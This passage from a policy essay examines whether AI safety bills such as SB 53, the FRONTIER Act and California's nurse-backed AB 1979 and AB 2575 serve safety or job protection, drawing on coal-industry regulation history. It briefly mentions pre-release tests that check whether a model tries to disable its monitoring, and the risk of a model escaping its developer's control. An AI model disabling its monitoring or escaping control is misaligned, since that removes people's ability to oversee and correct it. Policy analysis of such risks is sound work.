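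Job loss would also be hard to test for before a model is released. Evaluators can put a model in a simulated company to see whether it tries to disable its monitoring, but they can't use the simulation to learn how many firms will buy the model, whether those firms will cut staff or prices, or where dismissed workers will go. Answering those questions requires hiring and wage data from after the release, which a labour department could collect without delaying the safety tests.

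Most of the incidents the bill lists have nothing to do with employment, and the programme ends after seven years unless Congress renews it, so the labour clause doesn't show that the rest of the bill is a pretext. In its commentary *The Hawley-Blumenthal AI Risk Evaluation Act* (2025), MIRI, a research institute concerned with the risk of human extinction, called the bill "an exciting step" towards preventing catastrophe. Its support illustrates that people with no jobs at stake can want this law for its safety provisions alone.

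### Do these laws protect the big AI companies?

In October 2025 David Sacks, who advised the White House on AI, accused the AI company Anthropic of using fear to capture regulators. The accusation has a sound economic basis, because writing a safety framework and hiring auditors costs a large company about as much as a small one. A cost of $5 million a year would be 0.05% of revenue for a company that earns $10 billion and 25% for one that earns $20 million.

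If the small company closes and its customers bring the large one an extra $8 million in profit, the large company ends up $3 million ahead after paying for its own compliance. It would then have a reason to support a law that binds it. This applies Stigler's argument about newcomers to AI companies instead of licensed workers.

Size thresholds reverse this effect. If the law exempts companies with revenue of $500 million or less, only the large company pays. A company just above the threshold would pay 1% of its revenue, which is unlikely to ruin it. According to Mondaq's *New York's RAISE Act*, that law probably won't cover start-ups.

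The July version of the FRONTIER Act had three tiers:

| Tier | Threshold | Added duties |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | A model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations | Reports on models and incidents |
| Large | Also revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion of AI spending over three years | Published framework, yearly audit |
| Very large | Also revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion of AI spending over three years | Continuing assessment by a licensed verifier |

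The top tier contains roughly five companies, according to *Congress Moves at Tech Pace*. Training a model large enough for even the lowest tier costs tens of millions of dollars, so that tier excludes most start-ups, and the companies it includes can usually afford to produce a report.

The charge is stronger against a law that requires approval before release. If officials take six months over each model, OpenAI can keep selling its older ones, while a newcomer with a single product may run out of money. Third Way's *Check Before Launch* supports mandatory vetting but calls for it to be "pro-competitive". A deadline for officials would help newcomers, but if models can go on sale whenever officials miss it, dangerous ones may get through too.

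Companies' positions on frontier safety bills are better evidence of how they view these laws than what they might gain from them. If they saw the laws as protection from competitors, they should have welcomed strict ones, but several large developers, including OpenAI, Google and Meta, opposed SB 1047. According to the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee (2025), the Silicon Valley Leadership Group and the Chamber of Progress opposed SB 53 in its final stage, and three other business groups, including TechNet, opposed it unless amended. The bill would not bind many of the trade groups' members, which makes the groups' opposition more surprising if the law burdens only the leading developers.

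Anthropic endorsed SB 53. It already published a safety framework, so the law required little new from it and made its competitors publish one too. The endorsement could be self-interested, but a company might also support the law because it thought such frameworks were useful and didn't want to lose business to competitors without one.

Anthropic's own draft of a federal bill leaked in October 2026. It would have let the government block a model only if the model posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or doing over $1 billion in damage, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026). The risk had to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. SB 53 also lists chemical, radiological and nuclear weapons. The draft would have overridden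 some state laws and let companies pay their own evaluators, provided the payment didn't depend on the results.

*Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* (Hashim, 2026) argues that the draft is much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and could prevent stronger rules. Anthropic replied that it had openly advocated these "sensible policies" since June. A company might sincerely prefer narrow powers because it fears officials will misuse broad ones. But Anthropic also benefits from narrow powers, since its models are among those the government could block.

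On this record, the large companies have mostly sought lighter duties for themselves and have put less effort into burdening small competitors. This can still be regulatory capture, but it would harm the public through weak safety provisions, with little effect on the number of competitors, so someone looking for barriers to entry would miss it.

### Why a law without job protection can still fail

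A law that passes the checklist probably isn't job protection, but passing is weak evidence that it reduces catastrophic risk. SB 53 requires large developers to publish a framework and follow it, but lets them decide how much risk is acceptable. A company can comply easily by promising little, and the law may even encourage vaguer promises, because a company that promises a great deal can be fined if it falls short.

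The fines are also small. SB 53's maximum of $1 million per violation is less than two hours of revenue for a company that takes in $5 billion a year. If finishing a safety test would delay a launch by a week, paying the fine could cost much less than the delay. The July version of the FRONTIER Act would have allowed fines of up to $1 million per violation per day, and up to $10 million a day for defying an emergency order.

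A law may also exempt a dangerous developer from some of its requirements. Under that version, a company counted as large only if it had both high spending and more than $50 million in revenue. A laboratory that spent $10 billion on a powerful model and sold nothing would have had to report on models and incidents, but not to publish a framework or hire an auditor. The amended RAISE Act has a similar gap, which the original bill avoided by using spending on computing as its test.

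Computing thresholds become less accurate as methods improve. If developers need only a third as much computing each year as the year before to reach the same ability, a model that takes 2 × 10²⁶ operations today would take about 2 × 10²⁵ in two years. It would be just as dangerous but fall well under the threshold. The U.S. Congress' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), as introduced in July, let officials raise the threshold but not lower it.

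Even when a law sets a safety standard, officials may be unable to apply it. Under the July text, a verifier would ask whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. If a model would bring $20 billion in benefits and a catastrophe would cost $1 trillion, the model would pass if the chance of catastrophe were below 2%. One expert might put the chance at 1% and another at 3%, with no accident record to show who is right. The developer would also choose and pay the verifier, giving verifiers a reason to favour the lower figure. The bill tried to limit this by requiring verifiers to prove their independence from the industry and letting officials revoke their licences.

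Evaluators also need money and staff. Third Way puts CAISI's budget at $15 million, too little to assess models systematically. An earlier federal draft would have authorised $100 million a year, according to the *GAAIA Discussion Draft Section-by-Section* from Rep. Lori Trahan's office. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) criticises a framework in which CAISI must evaluate each model before release but can't block the release, and developers may go ahead if CAISI misses its deadline. An underfunded agency would miss many deadlines, so the requirement would be least effective when companies released the most models.

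The main weakness of the SAFE AI Act, the strictest bill, is that most of its measures would take effect only 18 months after it passed. The Commerce Secretary's power to halt models in an emergency would begin almost at once, but developers might release several more generations of models before the standards applied.

Nobody can judge these laws by counting catastrophes, because a decade might pass without one even under a useless law. Near misses are more common and could show sooner whether developers are keeping their models under control. But SB 53 requires a developer to report the theft of a model's weights only if someone dies or is injured as a result. The July version of the FRONTIER Act would have required developers to report any unauthorised access to weights, which could have alerted officials to the theft of a dangerous model before anyone used it.

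## What happens to safety provisions when the two motives merge

Many AI bills draw support both from people who fear harm to the public and from people who fear for their jobs. Often neither group has enough votes to pass a bill alone. If they work together, the law they get may differ from the one either would have written.

### Bootleggers and Baptists

The economist Bruce Yandle described this kind of mixed coalition in *Bootleggers and Baptists*, a 1983 article in the magazine Regulation. His example was the ban on Sunday alcohol sales in some American towns. Baptists supported it on moral grounds, while bootleggers, who sold alcohol illegally, gained because their legal competitors had to close for the day.

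The Baptists gave politicians a respectable reason to vote for the ban, and the bootleggers had a financial reason to keep supporting it. The two groups didn't need to meet or even approve of each other. Yandle argued that regulation lasts when it has both kinds of support. He also observed that industry and labour want regulators to protect them from technological change, among other things.

The coalition affects what a law contains as well as whether it passes. The bootleggers benefited when the legal shops closed on Sundays, but a serious campaign against Sunday drinking would have put them out of business. The Baptists got a law that banned Sunday sales but did little to stop the bootleggers from selling.

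### How a merger changes a law

Suppose a road safety group and a drivers' union both want a law on self-driving trucks. A strict braking standard would prevent 60 deaths a year, and requiring a human in the cab would prevent 40. The safety group prefers the braking standard but would accept either. The union gains only from the human in the cab, so the two groups campaign together for a safety rule that consists of keeping the job.

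An exit condition is also easy to lose in such negotiations. While the trucks are still dangerous, the safety group loses nothing by dropping it, because the restriction would stay in force anyway. The union has a strong reason to want it dropped, since lifting the restriction could end its members' jobs. The omission harms the public years later if the trucks become safer than human drivers but remain restricted.

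Sponsors may also give up safety provisions to win over undecided legislators. By Stigler's logic, a clause that keeps 10,000 people in work has 10,000 determined defenders, far more than a duty to publish test results has.

But merging the two motives can also make a safety law possible. If 35 members of a 100-seat legislature would vote for a bill because of safety and another 20 because of jobs, the bill passes only if it satisfies both groups. Workers can then help enforce the law, as safety committees in union coal mines help enforce mine safety rules.

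Two American laws on coal show how much the result can vary.

### Scrubbers and eastern coal

Burning coal releases sulphur dioxide, which damages lungs and causes acid rain. From 1971, new American power plants could emit no more than 1.2 pounds of the gas per million British thermal units (Btu) of heat. This was a performance standard, so a company could meet it either by installing a scrubber, which removes sulphur from the exhaust, or by burning low-sulphur coal, most of which came from the West.

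That threatened mines in the East and Midwest, where much of the coal was high in sulphur. *Clean Coal/Dirty Air* (1981), by Bruce Ackerman and William Hassler, describes how eastern coal producers and the miners' union joined environmental groups in backing a different rule. The 1977 Clean Air Act amendments required new plants to remove a percentage of the sulphur from whatever coal they burned. The Environmental Protection Agency set the figure at 70 to 90% in 1979, which in practice meant a scrubber on every new coal plant.

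The amendments also contained openly protective provisions. One let officials order plants to burn local coal to prevent unemployment.

Some typical figures show what the percentage rule changed:

| Coal | Scrubber | Sulphur dioxide per million Btu |
|---|---|---|
| Eastern, 3% sulphur | None | 5.0 pounds |
| Eastern, 3% sulphur | Removes 90% | 0.5 pounds |
| Western, 0.5% sulphur | None | 1.2 pounds |
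| Western, 0.5% sulphur | Removes 70% | 0.35 pounds |

Under the old rule, a company could burn the western coal without a scrubber. The new rule made it buy a scrubber whichever coal it burned, so it had less reason to pay for coal from a thousand miles away. A scrubber on the western plant removes less than a fifth as much sulphur dioxide as one on the eastern plant.

The environmentalists had a real argument, because a new plant with a scrubber was cleaner than one that relied on western coal alone. They also did more than repeat the coal industry's case. The Sierra Club, an environmental group, went to court to demand 90% removal at every new plant, including those that burned western coal.

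The rule applied only to new plants. Scrubbers made these plants more expensive, which gave companies a reason to keep old ones running. In the example, a new plant burning eastern coal with a scrubber emits 0.7 pounds less than a new plant burning western coal without one. But an old eastern plant emits 3.8 pounds more than the unscrubbed western plant that might have replaced it. Each old plant that stays open therefore cancels the gain from about five new ones of the same size.

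Ackerman and Hassler concluded that the policy would cost tens of billions of dollars and leave the air in some populous areas dirtier than a cheaper policy would. Power plants' sulphur dioxide emissions fell only 9%, from about 17.5 million tons in 1980 to 15.9 million in 1990, though plants generated over a third more electricity from coal by the end of the decade. We can't tell from these totals what would have happened under the old standard.

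In 1990 Congress capped total sulphur dioxide emissions from power plants, old and new, and let companies trade permits. Many switched to western coal, and emissions fell to about 11 million tons by 2000. The economist David Popp found that the percentage rule had also distorted research. Before 1990, newly patented designs made scrubbers cheaper to run but no better at removing sulphur, since companies gained nothing from exceeding the required percentage. After 1990, new designs also removed more sulphur.

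The rule didn't save many mining jobs for long. Coal employment fell by about two-fifths in the 1980s, mainly because each miner produced more.

### The miners' own safety law

In November 1968, an explosion at a mine in Farmington, West Virginia, killed 78 men. Three months later, tens of thousands of the state's miners went on strike over black lung, a disease caused by coal dust. Doctors, consumer advocate Ralph Nader and West Virginia congressman Ken Hechler campaigned alongside them for a stronger federal law. The union's leaders were much less enthusiastic than many of its members.

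The Federal Coal Mine Health and Safety Act of 1969 limited dust, required at least four full inspections of every underground mine each year, and introduced mandatory fines. It also let miners help enforce these rules. Their representatives could demand an inspection and accompany the inspector, and companies couldn't punish a miner for reporting a danger.

If an inspector closed a dangerous section of a mine, the company had to keep paying the miners for a limited time. This protected their pay and also served safety, because a miner who loses a day's wages whenever an inspector finds a hazard has a reason to hide the hazard.

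Deaths fell sharply, according to federal counts:

| Period | Deaths | Deaths per 1,000 miners per year |
|---|---|---|
| 1966–1969 | 969 | 1.8 |
| 1976–1979 | 530 | 0.5 |

Deaths rose at first, to 260 in 1970, when an explosion in Kentucky killed 38 men exactly a year after President Nixon signed the law. The table exaggerates the law's effect, because more miners were working in safer surface mines by the late 1970s and the later figures count office workers. But *Can Government Regulate Safety?* (1980), by Michael Lewis-Beck and John Alford, compared several federal mining laws and found that the 1969 law had reduced deaths, while a weaker law of 1952 had made little difference.

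The law was expensive. Output per underground miner fell by nearly half over the following decade, partly because of the new safety work and partly because of strikes and inexperienced recruits. Mines therefore needed more people to produce the same amount of coal, a result that a miner worried only about jobs might also have welcomed.

The main difference from the scrubber law was that the miners were the people in danger. A clause that failed to prevent explosions was useless to them, so they had a reason to defend the parts of the law that worked. In 1977, by contrast, eastern miners' jobs depended on power plants buying their coal, whether or not the air got cleaner.

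Nurses who work with AI have reasons to want both safety rules and job protection. A bad system can harm their patients and get them blamed for it, while a good one could replace some of their work.

### AB 1979 and the work that stayed reserved

The California Nurses Association sponsored two bills on AI in health care in 2026. The first, AB 1979, originally banned hospitals and clinics from using AI to "replace the use of professional judgment" by licensed staff. The ban covered assessing patients, educating their families and handing patients over to colleagues, according to *AB 1979 (Bonta)* (2026), an analysis for legislators by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection.

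A consumer group, Consumer Watchdog, supported the bill alongside the nurses and the state's labour federation. Doctors' groups, hospitals and technology companies opposed it. The California Medical Association warned that the ban would rule out useful tools even when a doctor supervised them. Incumbents don't always want the same thing, since many doctors run practices that could save money with AI, while most nurses are employees.

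The wording about professional judgment then changed twice:

| Version | What a hospital or clinic had to do |
|---|---|
| Early April | Not use AI to replace professional judgment |
| Committee's proposal | Base no clinical decision solely on AI, and ensure that a professional exercises independent judgment when approving one |
| Final law | Take "reasonable steps" to ensure that a professional "retains the ability" to exercise independent judgment |

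The last change matters most for safety. The committee's proposal required someone to think about each decision, but the final law requires only the ability to disagree, which a doctor who approves AI recommendations without reading them still has.

The duty to review became weaker, but the text now explicitly reserves some work for licensed people. GovBuddy's *AB 1979* (2026) shows that facilities may not use AI to "independently perform any clinical function" that the law requires a licensed person to perform, or to direct unlicensed staff in such work. The committee's version allowed penalties under health facility law and lawsuits under unfair competition law. The final section on clinical AI omits both and leaves enforcement mainly to the professions' own licensing boards.

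By the checklist, these changes look more like job protection than risk regulation. But the nurses probably didn't ask for all of them. Hospitals and doctors had objected to the broad duties, and a narrower law lets them keep tools that help patients.

The bill's author cited a 2023 experiment in which help from a biased AI model lowered clinicians' accuracy from 73% to 62% when they diagnosed patients from chest X-rays. This result supports testing a model before anyone uses it, which the law doesn't require.

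The Californian provision also has no condition under which it would stop applying. In 2018, the US Food and Drug Administration authorised a system that detects diabetic eye disease without a doctor interpreting the image. In a trial by Risa Wolf and colleagues (2024), all the young people offered this system completed their eye exam, compared with 22% of those referred to an eye specialist. If a court decided that the system performs a licensed function independently, Californian clinics would have to add a professional to each exam, however accurate the system was, and some patients might then go without an exam.

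One part of AB 1979 protects patients without protecting any job. It extends medical confidentiality law to companies that offer chatbots marketed for health care. The committee clarified this provision, and it stayed in the bill. The nurses' support may therefore have helped pass a privacy rule that had little to do with their employment.

### AB 2575 and the disclosure that disappeared

The second bill, AB 2575, had three main parts. It would have required hospitals to tell staff about the AI tools they used. It would have barred hospitals from punishing a worker solely for overriding an AI recommendation or for relying on one. And it would have prevented developers and hospitals from escaping liability in patient lawsuits by arguing that a nurse or doctor should have overridden the AI.

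The idea of a right to override predates the current wave of AI. CalMatters' record of the bill mentions AB 858 of 2022, which would have let hospital workers override new health technology and given their unions notice of it. The governor vetoed AB 858 at its sponsor's request.

AB 2575 also began with a ban on using technology to replace workers' professional judgment. Legislators removed this in April. The disclosure duty shrank later:

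| Stage | What staff would have been told |
|---|---|
| April | Written notice about each system, including their right to override it |
| Later Senate version | A list of systems and how they work, if staff asked |
| From 28 August | Nothing |

The sponsors appear to have made the last cut to win the votes they lacked. The bill needed 21 votes in the 40-member Senate. LegiScan's *CA AB2575* shows that it got 18 on 28 August, with 10 against and 12 not voting, and that the Senate agreed the same day to reconsider it. According to the history in GovBuddy's *AB 2575* (2026), an amendment of that date removed the disclosure duty, and the bill passed three days later. These records don't explain why the sponsors made the change, so their motive is inferred from the timing.

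Disclosure could have helped patients. CalMatters' record describes a sepsis warning tool that hundreds of hospitals used from 2017. It did well in its developer's own tests, but a 2021 study found that it missed two-thirds of cases. A nurse who knew this wouldn't have relaxed just because the alarm hadn't gone off.

The opponents disputed how useful the paperwork would be. The California Hospital Association complained in *Vote NO on AB 2575* (2026) that hospitals would have to describe much older software on forms written for modern AI models. That is a reasonable objection to the design of the forms, though legislators could have exempted the older systems.

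The liability clause stayed in the bill to the end. Suppose a developer's system causes $10 million of harm a year, and spending $2 million on testing would halve it. If the developer can avoid 80% of the claims by blaming clinicians, it pays $2 million a year in claims without testing and $1 million with it. Testing saves it $1 million but costs $2 million, so it won't test. If it has to pay for all the harm, testing saves it $5 million.

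National Nurses United, the Californian union's national affiliate, said the bill would stop companies from using health workers as scapegoats. Such a clause protects workers without guaranteeing them work. A company that can blame a nurse for the AI's mistakes has a reason to employ one alongside it, and the clause would have weakened that reason.

The right to override is harder to assess. The hospitals warned that it would give staff "unrestrained authority" to ignore potentially life-saving advice. The final text was narrower. Workers still had to meet the normal standard of care, and an employer could discipline them for bad treatment but not for the override alone.

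Even so, an override helps only if the worker can tell when the AI is wrong. If a nurse and an AI system disagree in 100 cases and the nurse is right in 40, a nurse who always overrides makes 60 mistakes, compared with 40 for one who never does. A nurse does best by overriding only in those 40 cases, and information about the system's weaknesses would make them easier to identify. The sponsors probably made the right to override less useful when they gave up disclosure.

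Governor Newsom vetoed AB 2575 on 30 September. According to Nonalgorithmic's *California kept clinical judgment in the law* (2026), a commentary by the physician Azra Bihorac, he objected in his veto message that the state's Labor Commissioner would have to decide questions about clinical standards beyond that office's expertise. He didn't discuss the liability clause in the message.

The bill tried to prevent this problem by stating that the commissioner need not rule on whether a worker had met the standard of care. But a hospital accused of retaliation would usually reply that it had punished the worker for bad care, and the commissioner would have to decide whether to believe it. The objection therefore has some merit. It also results from merging the two motives, because the sponsors had written a patient safety rule as a labour law and given it to a labour agency, when a health regulator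 might have been a better choice.

### What two bills cannot prove

It is tempting to conclude that a merger saves the jobs and loses the safety. AB 1979 reserved work for licensed staff and became law, while AB 2575 lost its disclosure duty and then failed altogether. But Newsom decided on two other health care AI bills on the same day, and they point the other way:

| Bill | Main content | Reserves work for professionals? | Outcome |
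|---|---|---|---|
| AB 1979 | Professional judgment, chatbot privacy | Yes | Signed |
| SB 903 | Limits on AI in mental health care | Yes | Vetoed |
| AB 2575 | Right to override, liability | No | Vetoed |
| SB 503 | Finding and reducing bias in AI tools | No | Signed |

SB 903 would have required a professional to interpret the results of mental health questionnaires scored by AI. Nonalgorithmic reports that Newsom found the bill's restrictions too broad, including its requirement for direct approval of routine screening. SB 503, which passed, requires developers and users of health care AI to look for biased effects and reduce them, but it doesn't reserve any task for professionals.

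Four bills are still too few to show a pattern, especially since one governor decided all of them in the same political circumstances. Unions had told Newsom that his decisions on nine AI bills would affect their support if he ran for president. He signed seven, according to *On AI, Newsom gives labor most of what it demanded* (Johnson, 2026), and vetoed the other two, which concerned health care workers. A governor without presidential ambitions might have decided differently.

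We also can't know what would have happened without the nurses. Consumer groups alone might have won a stronger disclosure law, or none at all. The drafting history shows which provisions disappeared and when, but not who traded them away or what they got in return.

### Should AI safety advocates ally with labour?

People who worry about catastrophic risks from AI disagree about whether to join forces with workers who worry about their jobs. A simple calculation shows what the choice depends on. Let p be the chance of passing a law that contains only safety provisions, and B the harm it would prevent. A merged law has a better chance, q, but prevents less harm, b, and its job protection causes some harm of its own, c. The alliance is worthwhile if

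q(b − c) > pB

Suppose a pure safety law would save 100 lives a year and has a 10% chance of passing, so it saves 10 a year on average. A merged law has a 50% chance and would save 40 lives a year, but its restrictions would cause 10 deaths because some people would lose a service. Its net benefit is 30 lives if it passes, or 15 on average, so it is the better choice. If the restrictions caused 25 deaths instead, the average would fall to 7.5 and the pure law would be better. Deaths from the restrictions may also increase as machines improve, so an exit condition makes an alliance safer.

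A law that prevents a catastrophe is worth having even if it also keeps some unnecessary truck drivers employed. The danger is that negotiators drop the safety provisions, leaving a law that only protects the drivers' jobs.

Anton Leicht, who writes about the politics of AI, has warned safety advocates about this kind of alliance. One reason to worry is that when advocates help build a movement around other people's grievances, those people may end up deciding what it asks for. The scrubber law supports this warning, because the environmentalists' partners needed a particular device on new plants and had no reason to clean up the old ones. AB 2575 also supports it to some extent, since its disclosure duty proved easier to give up than its worker protections.

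The 1969 mining law is the best evidence against the warning, because it would probably have been weaker without the miners' strike. But the miners faced the danger every day and knew a lot about it. Most workers whose jobs are threatened by AI have no special knowledge of whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon. The closest equivalent to the miners is the staff of AI companies, who might see such a danger first and whom SB 53 protects if they report it.

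An essay in Transformer, a publication about AI policy, argues for a broader movement. The case for one is strong when safety advocates are few, since legislators worry more about organised voters than about expert warnings. The seven union-backed bills that Newsom signed suggest that organised labour can get results, but unions had chosen those bills themselves. To get the same effort behind a frontier safety law, advocates would have to persuade unions to make it a priority, not just endorse it.

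The actors' union SAG-AFTRA supported SB 1047, and its support didn't weaken the bill's safety provisions because the bill contained no special benefit for actors. In the formula, b was as large as B and c was zero. But the support wasn't enough to get the bill signed. In September 2024 Newsom signed two laws that the union wanted on digital copies of performers, and twelve days later he vetoed SB 1047, which shows that a politician can satisfy one half of a coalition separately and then refuse the other half.

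A philosophy paper goes further and proposes using unrest over automation to win a ban, because a ban would need enormous public pressure and mass job losses might produce it before a catastrophe did. If the catastrophe were irreversible, a ban passed in response to it would come too late.

The cases suggest three problems with this plan. People angry about losing their jobs would want to ban the systems that replace them, such as customer service agents and self-driving trucks, but a company could obey that ban and still develop a far more dangerous model in its own laboratory. Generous payments to displaced workers could also calm the unrest without making AI any safer. And the unrest might come too late if dangerous capabilities arrive before many people lose their jobs.

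Workers and safety advocates can campaign together openly while giving different reasons, as the miners and their doctors did. But it would be dishonest for advocates to encourage anger about jobs while hiding that they wanted a ban for another reason. Workers who found out might leave the campaign, and legislators might then dismiss real evidence of danger as a pretext.

In 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, two of labour's closest allies in Congress, put forward a plan on AI. The cases are a reason to ask, about any such plan, who would still fight for each safety provision once the workers had what they needed. If nobody would, the sponsors are likely to drop that provision first when they are a few votes short.

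Safety advocates can reduce this risk through the terms they negotiate with their partners. They could offer displaced workers money or retraining instead of reserving a task for them, so that the workers' gain doesn't depend on keeping out a safe machine. They could also make the parts of a package depend on each other. California's legislature can write a bill so that it takes effect only if another bill also becomes law. If it had tied AB 1979 to AB 2575 in this way, Newsom could not have kept the benefits of the first without the second. But he might have vetoed both, and patients would then have lost the privacy rule as well.
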